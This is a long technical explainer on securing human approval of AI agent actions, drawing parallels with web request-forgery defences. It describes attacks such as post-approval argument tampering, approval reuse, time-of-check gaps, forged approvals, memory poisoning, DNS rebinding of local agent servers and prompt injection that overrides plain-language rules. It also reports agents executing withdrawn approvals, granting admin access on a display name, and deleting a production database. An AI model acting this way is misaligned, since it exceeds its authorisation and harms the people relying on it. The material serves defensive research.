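Tong and colleagues ran 210 trials in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company, and all ended as the researchers had specified in advance. In 30 more trials, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation at overlapping times. The cancellation won every time and no charge remained. Ten times, they also crashed their own system after a cancellation, and no duplicate resulted. Because the confirmation never won, the overlapping trials provide little evidence about what happens when it does. The researchers did separately test successful payments with lost replies.

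The protection can also expire. Resend, an email service in the same experiments, keeps idempotency keys for only 24 hours, so it can't block a late message after that. The prototype also adds delay. It took a median of 6.8 seconds to complete an ordinary action, compared with 2.9 seconds without the protection, and recovery after a lost reply took about ten seconds on average. These delays hardly matter for a supplier payment, but they would for an agent that makes hundreds of small calls.

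### Trials of changes after approval

Kodathala and colleagues tested four kinds of change or reuse after an approval:

- different arguments in an approved call
- a second use of a spent approval
- use of a standing permission for a new recipient
- a changed symbolic link, a file name that points to another file

All four attacks succeeded in every trial when the approval named only the run or session, and none succeeded against the full design. One-time codes also stopped none of the attacks that changed arguments or links, because a code contains nothing about the call it unlocks.

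The trials were scripted. A program played the compromised agent and used one technique in each scenario, software stood in for the phone, and a simulated approver made the decisions. The researchers judged success from a mock ledger, not from the agent's report, and they describe the result as expected. The trials are good evidence that the gateway works as designed, but they do not show how often such failures happen in real use or what an attacker who adapted to the gateway could do.

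Binding also cannot correct a mistaken approval. Some of the other designs in the trials bound each call but offered no standing permissions, so a message to a new recipient produced a new card. The simulated approver overlooked the changed recipient 20 percent of the time, a rate the researchers had assumed, and the gateway then correctly sent the approved message.

Exact binding can also make an agent less useful when the person must approve its actions before it starts. Tong and colleagues tested a strict version of AID-Guard that fixed the permitted calls and their arguments in advance. They took these from the reference solutions of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Of 48 harmless tasks, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 without protection and 20 with it, while Qwen3 Max fell from 42 to 25.

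Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent chose a permitted tool but gave it arguments that differed from the list. For example, it might word an email differently from the reference solution. Looser approvals, which allowed some variation and up to three uses, recovered some of the lost tasks.

The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues avoids this problem by requesting approval only after the agent has composed the call. In a replay of AgentDojo's reference solutions, it completed all 97 harmless tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The calls came from the benchmark and not from a model, so the replay did not test how well an agent copes with refusals. The trade-off is that the manager has to answer prompts during the task and cannot approve everything at the start.

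### When the same call does something else

The effect of a call can change even if the call and its digest stay the same. Suppose the agent reads invoice 1187 at nine, a colleague pays it by hand at ten, and the manager approves the agent's payment at eleven. The amount, account and invoice number still match what the manager saw, so the digest is still h₁, and a gateway that compares only digests will pay the supplier again.

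Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a fact, assumes it remains true, and acts after it has changed. Traditional examples involve files. An approval to run a script may name the file but not its contents, so the approved command does something different after someone edits the script.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied the problem in agents. They started with AgentDojo's 97 tasks and removed those that needed only one tool call, since the problem requires one call to check something and another to act on it. In 56 of the remaining 66 tasks, they found that the reference solution read some state and later relied on it without checking again. A change in that state could cause trouble, but they did not measure how often such changes happen in practice.

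They then tried three defenses, using GPT-4o as the main model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor for risky pairs of tools detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14 percent of those the agent planned itself. The third defense combined risky pairs of calls into a single operation, which removed the model's reasoning step between them.

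With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, and the average time between check and use fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The shorter gap makes an accidental or deliberate change between check and use much less likely, but still possible.

Combining the check and the action into one call helps little when a person has to approve the action, because the person decides after the check and before the action. This lengthens the gap between them from seconds to minutes or hours. The executor could instead check the relevant facts again after the approval, immediately before it acts.

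Products already in use have had both kinds of failure. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories in which the makers of three agent products described flaws they had since fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover the action that ran, even though nothing had changed since it was given. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change to something it depended on, such as a script, a link or the company's policy. Stricter binding would address the 12, but the other five also need a later check. These advisories don't show how common either failure is in general, because 13 of them concern the same product.

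### Checking again at the moment of payment

At the commit point, the moment when an action takes effect, AID-Guard checks that the request is still the approved one. If the approval depended on something that can change, such as a record in the company's accounts, the service that holds the record must also confirm that it is still at the approved version. The service makes this check as part of the operation itself, because the record could change between a separate check and the operation.

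Santos-Grueiro goes further and argues that the version of the record is not enough. An approval may have been withdrawn while the record stayed the same. If the manager changes their mind about invoice 1187 at half past eleven, nothing about the invoice or the supplier changes, so a version check succeeds and the payment goes through. The proposal, called commit-time authorization, therefore requires five things at the commit point:

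- a live approval that covers the exact action
- current values for the facts on which the approval depends
- completion of any earlier steps that the action needs
- a match between the approved action and the one about to run
- a route to execution that nobody has cancelled or replaced

A single approval must satisfy all of these conditions. Suppose a manager approves a payment when the supplier's record is at version 7. The record then changes to version 8, and a colleague approves the payment based on that version but later withdraws that approval. If an executor checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval was given for version 8, both checks will pass, the first because of the manager's approval and the second because of the colleague's. But no live approval covers the payment with the record at version 8.

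In symbols, with J for an approval and s for a condition, the executor has to establish

∃J ∀s: J satisfies s

which means that a single approval satisfies every condition. The careless check establishes only

∀s ∃J: J satisfies s

which allows a different approval for each condition. Santos-Grueiro prevents the mixture by requiring every piece of evidence to name the approval it belongs to. Proofs in Lean, another proof assistant, confirm that this works if those who issue the evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier. The mixture appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the 17 advisories.

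The approvals and the payments may also belong to different services, in which case the payment service cannot stop the approval service from changing its records halfway through a payment. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action. The payment service consumes the reservation in the same atomic step as the payment. If the manager withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. This takes at most τ + 2ε, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and each service's clock is within ε of the true time. A shorter lifetime leaves less time for a payment to go through after a withdrawal, but it causes more reservations to expire unused on a slow connection.

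Santos-Grueiro tested whether models notice by themselves that an approval no longer holds. In 18 tasks, someone withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. The models had been told that they could act only while the approval and its conditions still held. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 runs with an action that was no longer authorized, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When a notice arrived in time, the figures fell to one and zero. However, a notice can't help if the change comes after the model's last step.

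The approval software may not detect a change either. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, pauses for an approval and then runs the approved call without rechecking the approval or the records behind it. In 23 test runs, the relevant facts were changed during the pause, and LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. Adding Santos-Grueiro's check blocked all 28. The check took less than a millisecond on average, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

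A recheck can also be too strict. If the approval depends on the version of the supplier's whole record, changing the supplier's telephone number will block the payment. In the experiments, checks limited to the facts that mattered for the action allowed all nine harmless cases that a broader version check had refused. Approved changes to the same record can block each other too. When 16 arrived together, the first created a new version and the other 15 failed because their approvals were for the old one.

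Someone therefore has to decide which facts matter. For invoice 1187, the list might include that the invoice is unpaid, that the supplier's account is unchanged and that the manager has not withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro's guarantees do not cover facts missing from the list or effects that bypass the check. Wang likewise found that a token covering only the recorded fields of a call did not constrain the call's wider side effects.

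## Checking where a request and an approval come from

A synchronizer token shows indirectly that a request started on one of the bank's own pages, because only those pages contain the token. The browser also tracks which page started each request and can include that information in a header. The server then needs only a rule about which origins it accepts, rather than a secret.

### From Referer to Origin

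The Referer header contains the address of the page that started a request. A bank can accept a transfer if that address is on its own site and reject it if the address belongs to another site. If the header is missing, a check that Barth and colleagues call lenient accepts the request, while one they call strict rejects it. A lenient check, which Facebook's login form used in 2008, gives little protection because an attacker can make the browser omit the header. A strict check prevents this but also rejects requests from honest users whose Referer header was lost in transit.

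To find out how many users that would be, the researchers bought $100 of advertisements on each of two networks in April 2008. The advertisements appeared 283,945 times, in browsers at 163,767 network addresses. Each one made the browser send requests to two servers in the researchers' laboratory, over both plain HTTP and its encrypted form, HTTPS. The researchers also tested a new header they had designed, called Origin.

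| Header | Missing over HTTP | Missing over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Referer | roughly 3–11% | 0.05–0.22% |
| Origin | 0.029–0.112% | 0.008–0.020% |

The difference between HTTP and HTTPS suggests that network equipment, such as company proxies, removed most of the missing Referer headers, because a proxy can edit plain HTTP but usually can't edit encrypted traffic. Scripts on the page could often still read the referring address when the header was missing, so the browser itself was not withholding it. Privacy was a likely motive, because headers disappeared more often when a request went to a different domain, and the full address of a page can reveal a search query or the name of a confidential project.

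Barth and colleagues concluded that sites could use a strict Referer check over HTTPS, but not over HTTP. For the longer term, they proposed an Origin header, which contains only the scheme, host and port of the page and so reveals much less than Referer. Browsers would send it only with POST requests. A browser that could not identify the origin would send the word "null" instead of omitting the header. A missing header would therefore indicate an older browser, and an attacker could not make a newer browser look like an older one. Checking Origin also works for login forms, where tokens need a session created before the user logs in.

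The low figures for Origin are weaker evidence than they look, because the header was new in 2008 and nobody yet had a reason to set up a proxy to remove it. Some browser privacy extensions now remove it, which Valsorda, in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, considers a security vulnerability in the extensions.

### The browser compares the origins

To use the Origin header, a server needs its own origin to compare it with, and many servers don't have this information. An application often runs behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests from the internet and passes them on, sometimes under a different host name. Developers can enter the public origin in the application's settings, but they must then keep it correct everywhere the application runs.

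Fetch Metadata, a newer set of headers, avoids this problem because the browser makes the comparison itself. The most important header, Sec-Fetch-Site, has four possible values. It is "same-origin" if the request came from the same origin, "same-site" if it came from another origin within the site, "cross-site" if it came from a different site, and "none" if the user started it directly, for example from a bookmark. All major browsers have sent the header since 2023.

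Valsorda combined the two kinds of header into one procedure. Go (2025), a programming language that began at Google, includes it in its standard library from version 1.25 under the name CrossOriginProtection. The server takes these steps in order and stops at the first that gives an answer:

1. Allow every GET, HEAD or OPTIONS request, since these methods should not change anything.
2. Allow the request if its Origin header exactly matches an entry on the site's list of trusted origins.
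3. If there is a Sec-Fetch-Site header, allow the values "same-origin" and "none" and reject all others.
4. If there is neither a Sec-Fetch-Site nor an Origin header, allow the request.
5. Compare the host and port in the Origin header with the Host header, which contains the name the request was addressed to. Allow the request if they match and reject it if they don't.

The forged bank transfer fails at step 3 because it is a POST request from an origin that the bank does not trust, and the customer's browser labels it "cross-site". A transfer from the bank's own form passes at the same step. The developer does not have to add anything to the form, so the protection does not depend on remembering to do so for every form.

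Microsoft's .NET 11 turns on a similar check by default for applications built in the usual way, according to Duende Software (2026). OWASP, a non-profit organization that publishes security guidance for developers, has also changed its advice. In November 2025 a contributor, mkhanas (2025), proposed presenting Fetch Metadata as an alternative to tokens. The security firm Y-Security's *Cross-Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet* reproduces the OWASP guidance as it stood in late November 2026. That version gives Fetch Metadata its own section next to tokens and requires a fallback to the older origin headers for browsers that don't send Fetch Metadata. It still lists checks that use only Origin or Referer as additional measures, under "defense in depth". MDN also lists Fetch Metadata as one of three alternative main defenses.

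### Missing headers, proxies and sibling subdomains

Step 4 resembles the lenient Referer check but is better justified. Browsers released since 2020 send an Origin header with every POST request, so a request with neither header probably comes from a program other than a browser, such as a company's accounting script, which presents its own credentials. Request forgery requires a browser that adds the user's credentials automatically, so Valsorda considers it safe to allow such requests.

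This reasoning fails if something removes both headers between the browser and the server. According to the guidance that Y-Security reproduces, proxies and gateways commonly do this, and servers should block requests without the headers for sensitive operations. The two recommendations suit different services. Blocking these requests would stop legitimate traffic to a public interface that many programs call, but it would stop little on a page where a manager approves payments, because only browsers load that page.

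Sec-Fetch-Site is also missing when the site itself uses plain HTTP, because browsers send the header only to HTTPS addresses and to services on the user's own machine. The server then falls back on step 5. If a reverse proxy has changed the Host header, the server rejects genuine requests until someone adds the public origin to the trusted list. The Host header also doesn't include the scheme, so in a browser from before 2023, a page on the unencrypted version of a site can pass for one on the encrypted version, and anyone who controls the network can write that page. Sites can reduce this risk by telling browsers to use only HTTPS.

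A null origin is different from a missing one. Browsers send "null" after some redirects between origins, for example, or when a page has asked them not to reveal its address. The value doesn't identify any site, so the server has to treat the request as foreign. Go's tests expect a refusal when the origin is null and there is no Sec-Fetch-Site header. Some developers accept null origins to avoid losing the 1 or 2 percent of traffic that arrives without usable headers, but attackers can exploit this. Sec-Fetch-Site largely solves the problem, because it still shows that a request came from the bank's own page when that page has hidden its address.

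Go's procedure rejects a "same-site" request, such as one from a sibling subdomain, unless its origin is on the trusted list. It therefore blocks a payment request from a script on the company's old blog. Same-site cookies would let that request through, because they treat the whole site as one. Simon Willison describes a similar check for the data-publishing tool Datasette. In his example, the check refuses a form that one subdomain of his website submits to another, even though he runs both. Refusing by default is sensible because a developer can list a trusted subdomain but may not know about a neglected one.

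Nearly every site also needs some exceptions, such as for single sign-on, and these can fail too. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) describes a flaw in version 1.25.0, fixed in 1.25.1, that could make an exception cover more requests than the developer intended. The application might then process the extra requests without any check. Developers of an approval system that exempts some tools likewise have to make sure the exemption covers only those tools.

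### Who writes the evidence

The check works because the customer's browser writes the header and the attacker does not control that browser. MDN's *Fetch metadata* explains that such headers are "forbidden", meaning that a page's scripts cannot set or modify them. An attacker can write a separate program that sends any header, but as Nette's *A Quarter Century of CSRF. Now the Browser Finally Handles It* points out, that program does not have the customer's cookies. To use the cookies, the attacker has to go through the customer's browser, which labels the request correctly.

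A tool call can also have a field for its origin. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, each call includes a claim about whether it came from the user's request or from the agent acting on its own, and the gateway can treat calls labeled as the agent's own more strictly. The agent fills in this field, so the approval card marks the claim as asserted by the agent and not verified, and the researchers do not count the stricter treatment as a defense.

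Suppose the agent has read the email with different bank details for the supplier and proposes a payment to that account, labelled as the manager's request. The label is only as reliable as the agent, and the approval step exists because the agent may be unreliable. The label can be wrong even without deception by the agent, because an agent that has followed the email's text as though it were the manager's instruction may well attribute the payment to the manager.

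Only a component that the agent cannot influence can provide reliable evidence of where a call or message came from. In aiAuthZ, Kodathala's earlier system, a gateway on a separate host ties each incoming message to an identified user. A record from such a gateway can show that the manager sent a message in this session and what it contained.

| Evidence | Who writes it | Can the party being checked choose it? |
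|---|---|---|
| Origin or Sec-Fetch-Site header | The customer's browser | No |
| Claim that the user asked for the call | The agent | Yes |
| Display name in a chat | The holder of the account | Yes |
| Record of the manager's message | A gateway on a separate host | No |
| Passkey signature on an approval | The manager's phone | No |

A reliable record of messages still proves less about where a tool call came from than Sec-Fetch-Site proves about where a form submission came from. The gateway's record could show that at nine o'clock the manager asked the agent to pay invoice 1187, but not where the agent found the account number. The main exception is a call that trusted software specified before the agent read anything from outside. For other calls, the record can help the executor decide whether to ask for approval, but it cannot replace approval of the call itself.

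### The channel that carries the answer

The manager's answer needs the same scrutiny as the agent's request. Kodathala and colleagues recount incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in 2026 in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the person who had requested it, who was not the agent's owner. In another, two agents rightly distrusted an email sent in their owner's name, but then asked whoever was using a chat account to confirm that the account was genuine, though it might also have been compromised.

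The agents in these incidents were right to ask, but the channel they used could not show who was answering, and asking again on it would not have helped. In a third incident, an agent accepted someone as its owner because of the display name and tone of the messages, and gave that person administrative access. Anyone can choose a display name, so it has the same weakness as the agent's claim about where a call came from.

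If the agent passes on the "yes" for invoice 1187, the executor has only the agent's claim that a person approved it. Many agent frameworks work roughly this way. The function that collects the answer runs in the same process as the agent, so Kodathala and colleagues treat the answer as something the agent could tamper with, whatever the approval prompt looks like.

In their own design, the answer goes straight from the manager's phone to the gateway, which checks that the signed page origin matches its own. The approval thus carries something like an Origin header, but one protected by a signature. The gateway also refuses the agent's session token at every address used for approving calls, so the agent cannot approve a payment just by finding the page.

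The benefit of a separate phone is less clear. The researchers compared their full design with one that displayed the same trustworthy card on the agent's own computer and used no phone or signature. The attack success rates were the same in 137 of 140 comparisons on scripted attacks, and in every comparison based on the AgentDojo tasks. The three differences arose because only the full design offered standing permissions. However, the simulated attackers controlled the agent but never the computer's display, so the experiment could not have shown the main benefit of a phone. The results suggest that a confirmation on the same computer can be enough if the agent cannot reach it. A phone matters when the agent might take over the computer, and an outsider can also verify the phone's signature afterwards.

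### Approval pages and settings as web endpoints

An approval page is also an ordinary web page with a button that changes something on a server. If the manager signs in with a cookie and the server accepts the approval based on that cookie alone, another site could make the manager's browser send the approval. The executor would then receive an approval from the right person's session for exactly the call it was about to run, and the digest would match. Binding would not prevent this forgery because it protects only the contents of an approval.

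The server therefore needs a synchronizer token or a Sec-Fetch-Site check on the approval request. The pending call's identifier cannot serve as the token, even if it is long and random, because the agent has access to it in designs like Kodathala's. Requiring a passkey signature is stronger than either, since browsers do not attach signatures automatically the way they attach cookies.

An approval link in an email should only display the approval card, and the decision itself should be a POST request. Opening a link sends a GET request, and Go's procedure allows every GET request on the assumption that it changes nothing. If opening the link approved the payment, the procedure would allow the approval without checking where it came from.

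The same protection has to cover the agent's settings, which may include pages where the manager registers a new phone, grants a standing permission or turns approvals off. A forged change to these settings could affect every later payment, not just the one that a forged approval affects. The agent might also no longer need to show approval cards, so none would reveal the change.

### Forged entries in an assistant's memory

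Many assistants store facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. If the address that accepts new memories lacks protection against request forgery, another site could use the signed-in user's browser to add an entry of the attacker's choosing. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) construct this scenario by analogy with known attacks. They did not test it, though they did test another attack in the paper.

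An ordinary forged request can plant a false memory, but the memory has no effect until the agent retrieves it, which may be weeks later and during an unrelated task. A forged bank transfer, by contrast, moves money as soon as the server accepts it. If an attacker had added a false account number for the supplier, the agent might use it when the next invoice arrived. The user would have no hostile page open by then, and an investigator who looked only at that day's activity would find nothing wrong.

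A false fact in the entry is enough, even without an instruction, so a filter that looks for text addressed to the model could miss it. An approval card that displayed the account number could help the manager notice the error, but only if they knew the correct number or checked the displayed number against the invoice.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend defenses at two levels. The web server should protect memory changes with tokens, origin checks and restrictive cookie settings, and should ask the user to confirm important changes. These are established web defenses, and there is little reason to expect them to work less well here than on a transfer form.

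The assistant should also treat whatever it retrieves from memory as untrusted. It should keep a record of where each entry came from and distinguish entries the user approved from those added in passing. No entry should be able to override safety rules, limits on tools or decisions about transactions. The paper does not evaluate these recommendations, so they have less evidence behind them. As with any other evidence of provenance, the agent must not be able to edit the record of where an entry came from, because it could then mark a false entry as approved. The memory service therefore has to write that record.

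### Services on the user's own computer

Agents often reach their tools through small web servers that run on the user's computer. Some of these servers have no login because they accept connections only from the same machine, and their developers assume that any program on it is entitled to use them. Every program on the machine, including the user's browser, therefore has ambient authority based on its position on the network.

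Ordinary origin checks can miss DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the network address that their domain name points to, so that the browser treats a service on the user's computer as having the same origin as the attacker's page. If the service uses plain HTTP, the browser leaves out Sec-Fetch-Site, because the URL names the attacker's domain rather than the user's own machine. Go's procedure then falls back on comparing Origin with Host, and allows the request because both contain the attacker's domain. Valsorda designed the procedure to prevent the misuse of cookies and left rebinding to other defenses.

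The local service has to compare the headers with a fixed list of its own names. The attacker's domain will not be on the list, even though it appears in both headers. In 2008, Barth and colleagues suggested checking the Host header this way.

The current Model Context Protocol specification (2026) requires a related check. A server that communicates over HTTP must validate the Origin header on every incoming connection and respond with 403 Forbidden if the header is present and invalid. This refusal rule does not cover requests without an Origin header, and most browsers omit the header from same-origin GET requests. Checking the Host header as well covers those requests.

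Software libraries have not always included the check. Before version 1.4.0, the protocol's Go library did not turn on protection against rebinding by default, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. A malicious website could therefore send requests to a server and use its tools if the server ran on the user's own computer over HTTP without authentication. The fix turned the protection on by default for local servers, as Mondoo's *GHSA-xw59-hvm2-8pj6* describes.

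The libraries for two other languages had similar gaps. The Rust library gained its check in April 2026. It now accepts only requests whose Host header contains a name for the local computer, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx*. The Ruby library validated neither the Host nor the Origin header until version 0.23.0, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63118*.

A fix can also depend on the user turning it on. MCP Toolbox for Databases, which gives agents access to databases, added a setting in version 0.25.0 that limits the host names it accepts. Debian's *CVE-2026-11624* explains that the setting still allows every host by default, to avoid breaking existing installations, and that the program displays a warning when it starts. Anyone who overlooks the warning has no more protection than before, so a local service that accepts approvals should restrict host names by default.

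## Limiting the authority that travels automatically

With synchronizer tokens and origin checks, the browser still sends the customer's cookie with a forged request, and the server looks for other evidence that the request is genuine. A server can also set a cookie with the SameSite attribute, which makes the browser omit the cookie from some requests from other sites.

### Which requests carry the cookie

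The draft standard by Bingler and colleagues defines three values for the SameSite attribute. With Strict, the browser sends the cookie only on requests from the same site. With Lax, it also sends the cookie on cross-site requests that change the page in the address bar (top-level navigation), provided they use a safe method such as GET. With None, it sends the cookie whichever site the request comes from.

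Suppose the bank tries each value on its session cookie while a customer is signed in:

| Request to the bank | Strict | Lax | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own transfer form (POST) | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| A form on the bank's old blog, on another subdomain (POST) | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| A link the customer clicks in web-based email (GET) | Not sent | Sent | Sent |
| An image on a foreign page (GET) | Not sent | Not sent | Sent |
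| A form on a foreign page (GET) | Not sent | Sent | Sent |
| A form on a foreign page (POST) | Not sent | Not sent | Sent |

Under Strict or Lax, the forged transfer in the last row reaches the bank without the cookie, so the server treats it as a request from someone who has not signed in. This protection works even if the developer forgot to add a defense to the transfer form.

The Strict setting can confuse honest users. Bingler and colleagues give the example of someone who clicks a link in their webmail to a confidential project. The browser leaves the cookie off, so the project's site, which hides such pages from anyone not logged in, reports that the page doesn't exist. Refreshing doesn't help, because the browser still treats the request as cross-site. If it sent the cookie the second time, a user could complete a forged request by refreshing the page.

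The draft solves this with two cookies. A "read" cookie set to Lax lets the user see pages after following a link. A "write" cookie set to Strict permits changes, and if it is missing, the site asks the user to sign in again before making any. web.dev's *SameSite cookies explained* similarly recommends Lax for cookies that affect what a site displays and Strict for those tied to user actions.

### Trusted subdomains and GET requests

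The browser sends even a Strict cookie with a request from the bank's old blog, because the blog and the bank's application belong to the same site. A site that relies on SameSite therefore has to trust all its subdomains, as MDN points out. The "\_\_Host-" prefix protects a token cookie from sibling subdomains, but it doesn't help here because it limits which server can set and receive the cookie, not which pages can start a request that carries it.

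Hosting services avoid part of this problem through the Public Suffix List, which browsers use to decide where one site ends and another begins. The list includes github.io, so browsers treat two customers' projects there as separate sites. They normally treat a company's own subdomains as part of the same site.

Browsers also differ in whether they treat the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site as the same site. According to *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Chrome has treated them as different for SameSite since 2020, but Firefox and Safari had not adopted the change by 2025. In those two browsers, a request from a forged page on the unencrypted version to the encrypted one still counts as same-site.

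Lax has a further weakness, shown in the table's row for a foreign form that uses GET. The browser sends the cookie because submitting the form is a top-level navigation with a safe method. This is harmless if GET requests change nothing, but on some sites they do. Some web frameworks also let a GET request be treated as a POST, so a site can be exposed even if its developers believe it accepts changes only by POST.

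Bingler and colleagues call Lax reasonable as an extra layer of defense but not robust by itself. They rate Strict much higher, but still advise developers to add tokens.

### Browser defaults and sign-on

A site gets the protection of Strict or Lax reliably only if its developers set the SameSite attribute, and for years most did not. In 2020, Chrome began treating cookies without the attribute as Lax. This change could protect sites that had not set the attribute, but it also broke some sign-on flows.

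When a site lets another service verify its users, the login may end with a POST request from that service back to the site. The site expects the request to carry a cookie it set moments earlier to keep track of the login. If that cookie is marked SameSite=Lax, the browser leaves it out because the request is a cross-site POST, and the login fails.

Chrome's developers therefore added an exception, which the Chromium Blog (2020) presented as temporary. If a cookie has no SameSite attribute and is at most two minutes old, Chrome still sends it on a top-level cross-site POST. A session cookie can be that new, so the default may not protect a customer who has just signed in.

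Mozilla had more trouble. Mozilla's *Implement sameSite lax-by-default 2 minutes tolerance for unsafe methods* records that its developers built the same two-minute tolerance to avoid breaking a Microsoft login. They later turned on Lax by default for Firefox 96, after spot checks of the test version found no new problems, but reversed the change when too many websites broke. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Willison (2024) said that the default could not ship without the two-minute exception, and that the exception left many of the attacks possible.

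The major browsers now treat a cookie with no SameSite attribute differently:

| Browser | Default treatment |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Lax since version 80, with the two-minute exception |
| Edge | Lax since version 86 |
| Safari | Lax since iOS 18 and macOS Sequoia |
| Firefox | None |

The entry for Safari comes from a developer's comment in the bug tracker of WebKit, Safari's engine. Some older guides still list Safari as lacking the default. In a test reported to Mozilla in 2024, the earlier Safari 17.4.1 stopped sending such cookies on cross-site POST requests after two minutes, as Chrome did, but Firefox 125 kept sending them. In Mozilla's *[meta] Enable sameSite=lax by default*, a developer confirmed that Firefox uses None when the attribute is missing and said there were no plans to try again in 2025.

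Chromium's *SameSite Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says Chrome will eventually remove its exception, but the November 2026 text of the draft standard still permits one. The IESG (2025), which approves internet standards, approved the draft in December 2025.

Developers can avoid these differences by explicitly setting Strict or Lax, because the exception applies only to cookies with no SameSite attribute. They can't rely on browsers to block cookies set to None. According to Chrome's *PSA*, Chrome was restoring third-party cookies, which accompany content embedded from another site, for the 1 percent of users who had lost them in a test.

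### Credentials that end with the task

SameSite withholds authority by default, so the server doesn't have to catch every bad request that carries that authority. Under the same principle, an agent would receive only the credentials each task needs and lose them when the task ends.

To pay invoice 1187, the agent has to read the invoice and propose a payment. A per-task credential could let it read the folder of unpaid invoices until the payment is complete. The credential would not let the agent open personnel files or delete anything, even if an email misled it. The bank credentials would stay with the executor. This division resembles the draft standard's two cookies, since the agent can look things up freely but needs separate authority to make a change.

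Some products already limit what an agent can reach, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. Google's Agent Development Kit uses OAuth scopes, which restrict a credential to certain operations. OpenAI's Codex turns off network access by default, and Manus runs each session on an isolated virtual machine. These limits do not all end with the task. For example, an OAuth credential's lifetime is set separately from its scope.

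Excess authority can turn an ordinary mistake into a serious loss. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. If that is right, giving the agent credentials for only the development database would have prevented it, whatever the agent decided to do.

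Withholding authority can also reduce how many approvals people need to give. Anthropic reports that Claude Code, its coding agent, shows 84 percent fewer approval prompts when it runs commands in a sandbox and automatically approves those that stay inside. The sandbox needs a well-chosen boundary, because nobody reviews what happens within it.

A per-task credential has a weakness similar to that of a same-site cookie. It works for any call inside its boundary, just as a Strict cookie accompanies requests from every subdomain. If the credential allowed payments, the agent could use it to pay the account named in a misleading email, so the payment still needs an approval bound to the exact call. The closest equivalent in the design by Kodathala and colleagues is narrower than a per-task credential, because it is a short-lived token that a service accepts once, for one approved action.

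### How far a click on "allow" reaches

The survey by Wang and colleagues found permissions with very different scopes:

| Scope | Examples | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Claude Code's default prompts, Manus | After one command or call |
| Per plan | Devin | When the agent finishes the approved plan |
| Per session | GitHub's Copilot CLI, Cursor's Auto-Run mode | When the session closes |
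| Per tool | OpenClaw's allow and deny lists | When someone edits the list |
| "Always allow" | Claude Code, Manus | At the end of the session or never, depending on the product |
| User-written rules | Gemini CLI, Codex | When someone edits the rules |

A permission's scope depends on what it covers as well as how long it lasts. Kodathala and colleagues found that OpenClaw ties its "allow always" permission to a command's arguments and working directory, so the permission can last a long time without covering every command the agent might run. A session permission that covers all commands expires sooner but is much broader. For a payment agent, permission to make any payment for an hour could do more damage than permanent permission to pay one supplier a small amount.

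User-written rules also vary in how well the software enforces them. Gemini CLI reads rules from a configuration file that can distinguish between values of a single argument, so ordinary code can check whether a call complies. Claude Code and Cursor also accept plain-language instructions, which the model reads and is supposed to follow. A successful prompt injection can override these instructions, and Wang and colleagues compare relying on them to "asking the agent to promise to behave".

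Unfortunately, people without programming experience mostly write rules in plain language. A model could translate these into enforceable rules, but the results so far are incomplete. In AgentSpec, a research system that the survey covers, model-generated rules had a recall of about 71 percent, which Wang and colleagues interpret as missing nearly 30 percent of the necessary constraints.

Permissions also tend to grow. Most of the surveyed products let a user widen an agent's permissions during a session but offer no equally convenient way to narrow them. Wang and colleagues name Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw as the only systems that support narrowing, although they note elsewhere that users can edit Claude Code's settings. They found hardly any product that shows how permissions have accumulated during a session.

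A restrictive default does not prevent this growth, because users often relax a setting to finish a task and later forget that they did. Browser makers faced similar pressure when Lax broke sign-on, but their exception lasts only two minutes. A permission granted for one task should also expire automatically, since the user is unlikely to remember to withdraw it.

### What a standing permission must fix

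A company that pays the same supplier every week may reasonably want to avoid an approval card for each payment. A standing permission is safe only if it limits how later payments may differ from the one the manager saw.

Kodathala and colleagues start from a specific approved call. If the manager ticks "allow similar" on its card, the gateway builds a standing permission from the call and fixes every argument at its approved value, except those it explicitly allows to vary within a limit. The agent does not help write the permission, so it cannot loosen an argument that the manager expected to stay fixed.

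| Part of the permission | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Tool and session | Fixed |
| Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses | Always fixed |
| Amount | May vary up to a cap |
| Free text, such as a message | May vary up to a maximum length |
| Other arguments | Fixed |
| Number of uses, total amount and expiry | Limited |

The distinction between amounts and accounts is sensible. If the amount can vary up to $500, the manager knows the most that one payment can cost, but letting the account vary means the money can go to anyone, and the harm has no similar limit.

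Free text is harder to limit. A maximum length does not control what a message says, so an agent with permission to email the supplier could still include confidential prices. The proofs by Kodathala and colleagues show that a call made under a standing permission uses the approved tool and recipient and stays within the approved amount and number of uses, but they do not cover free text. When the content of a message matters, the agent should ask for approval each time.

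If the permission for weekly payments fixes the invoice number at 1187, the agent can't use it for next week's invoice. Leaving the number open lets the agent record a payment against the wrong invoice or pay invoice 1187 again. The executor then has to check before every payment that the invoice is unpaid.

### Three payments under one permission

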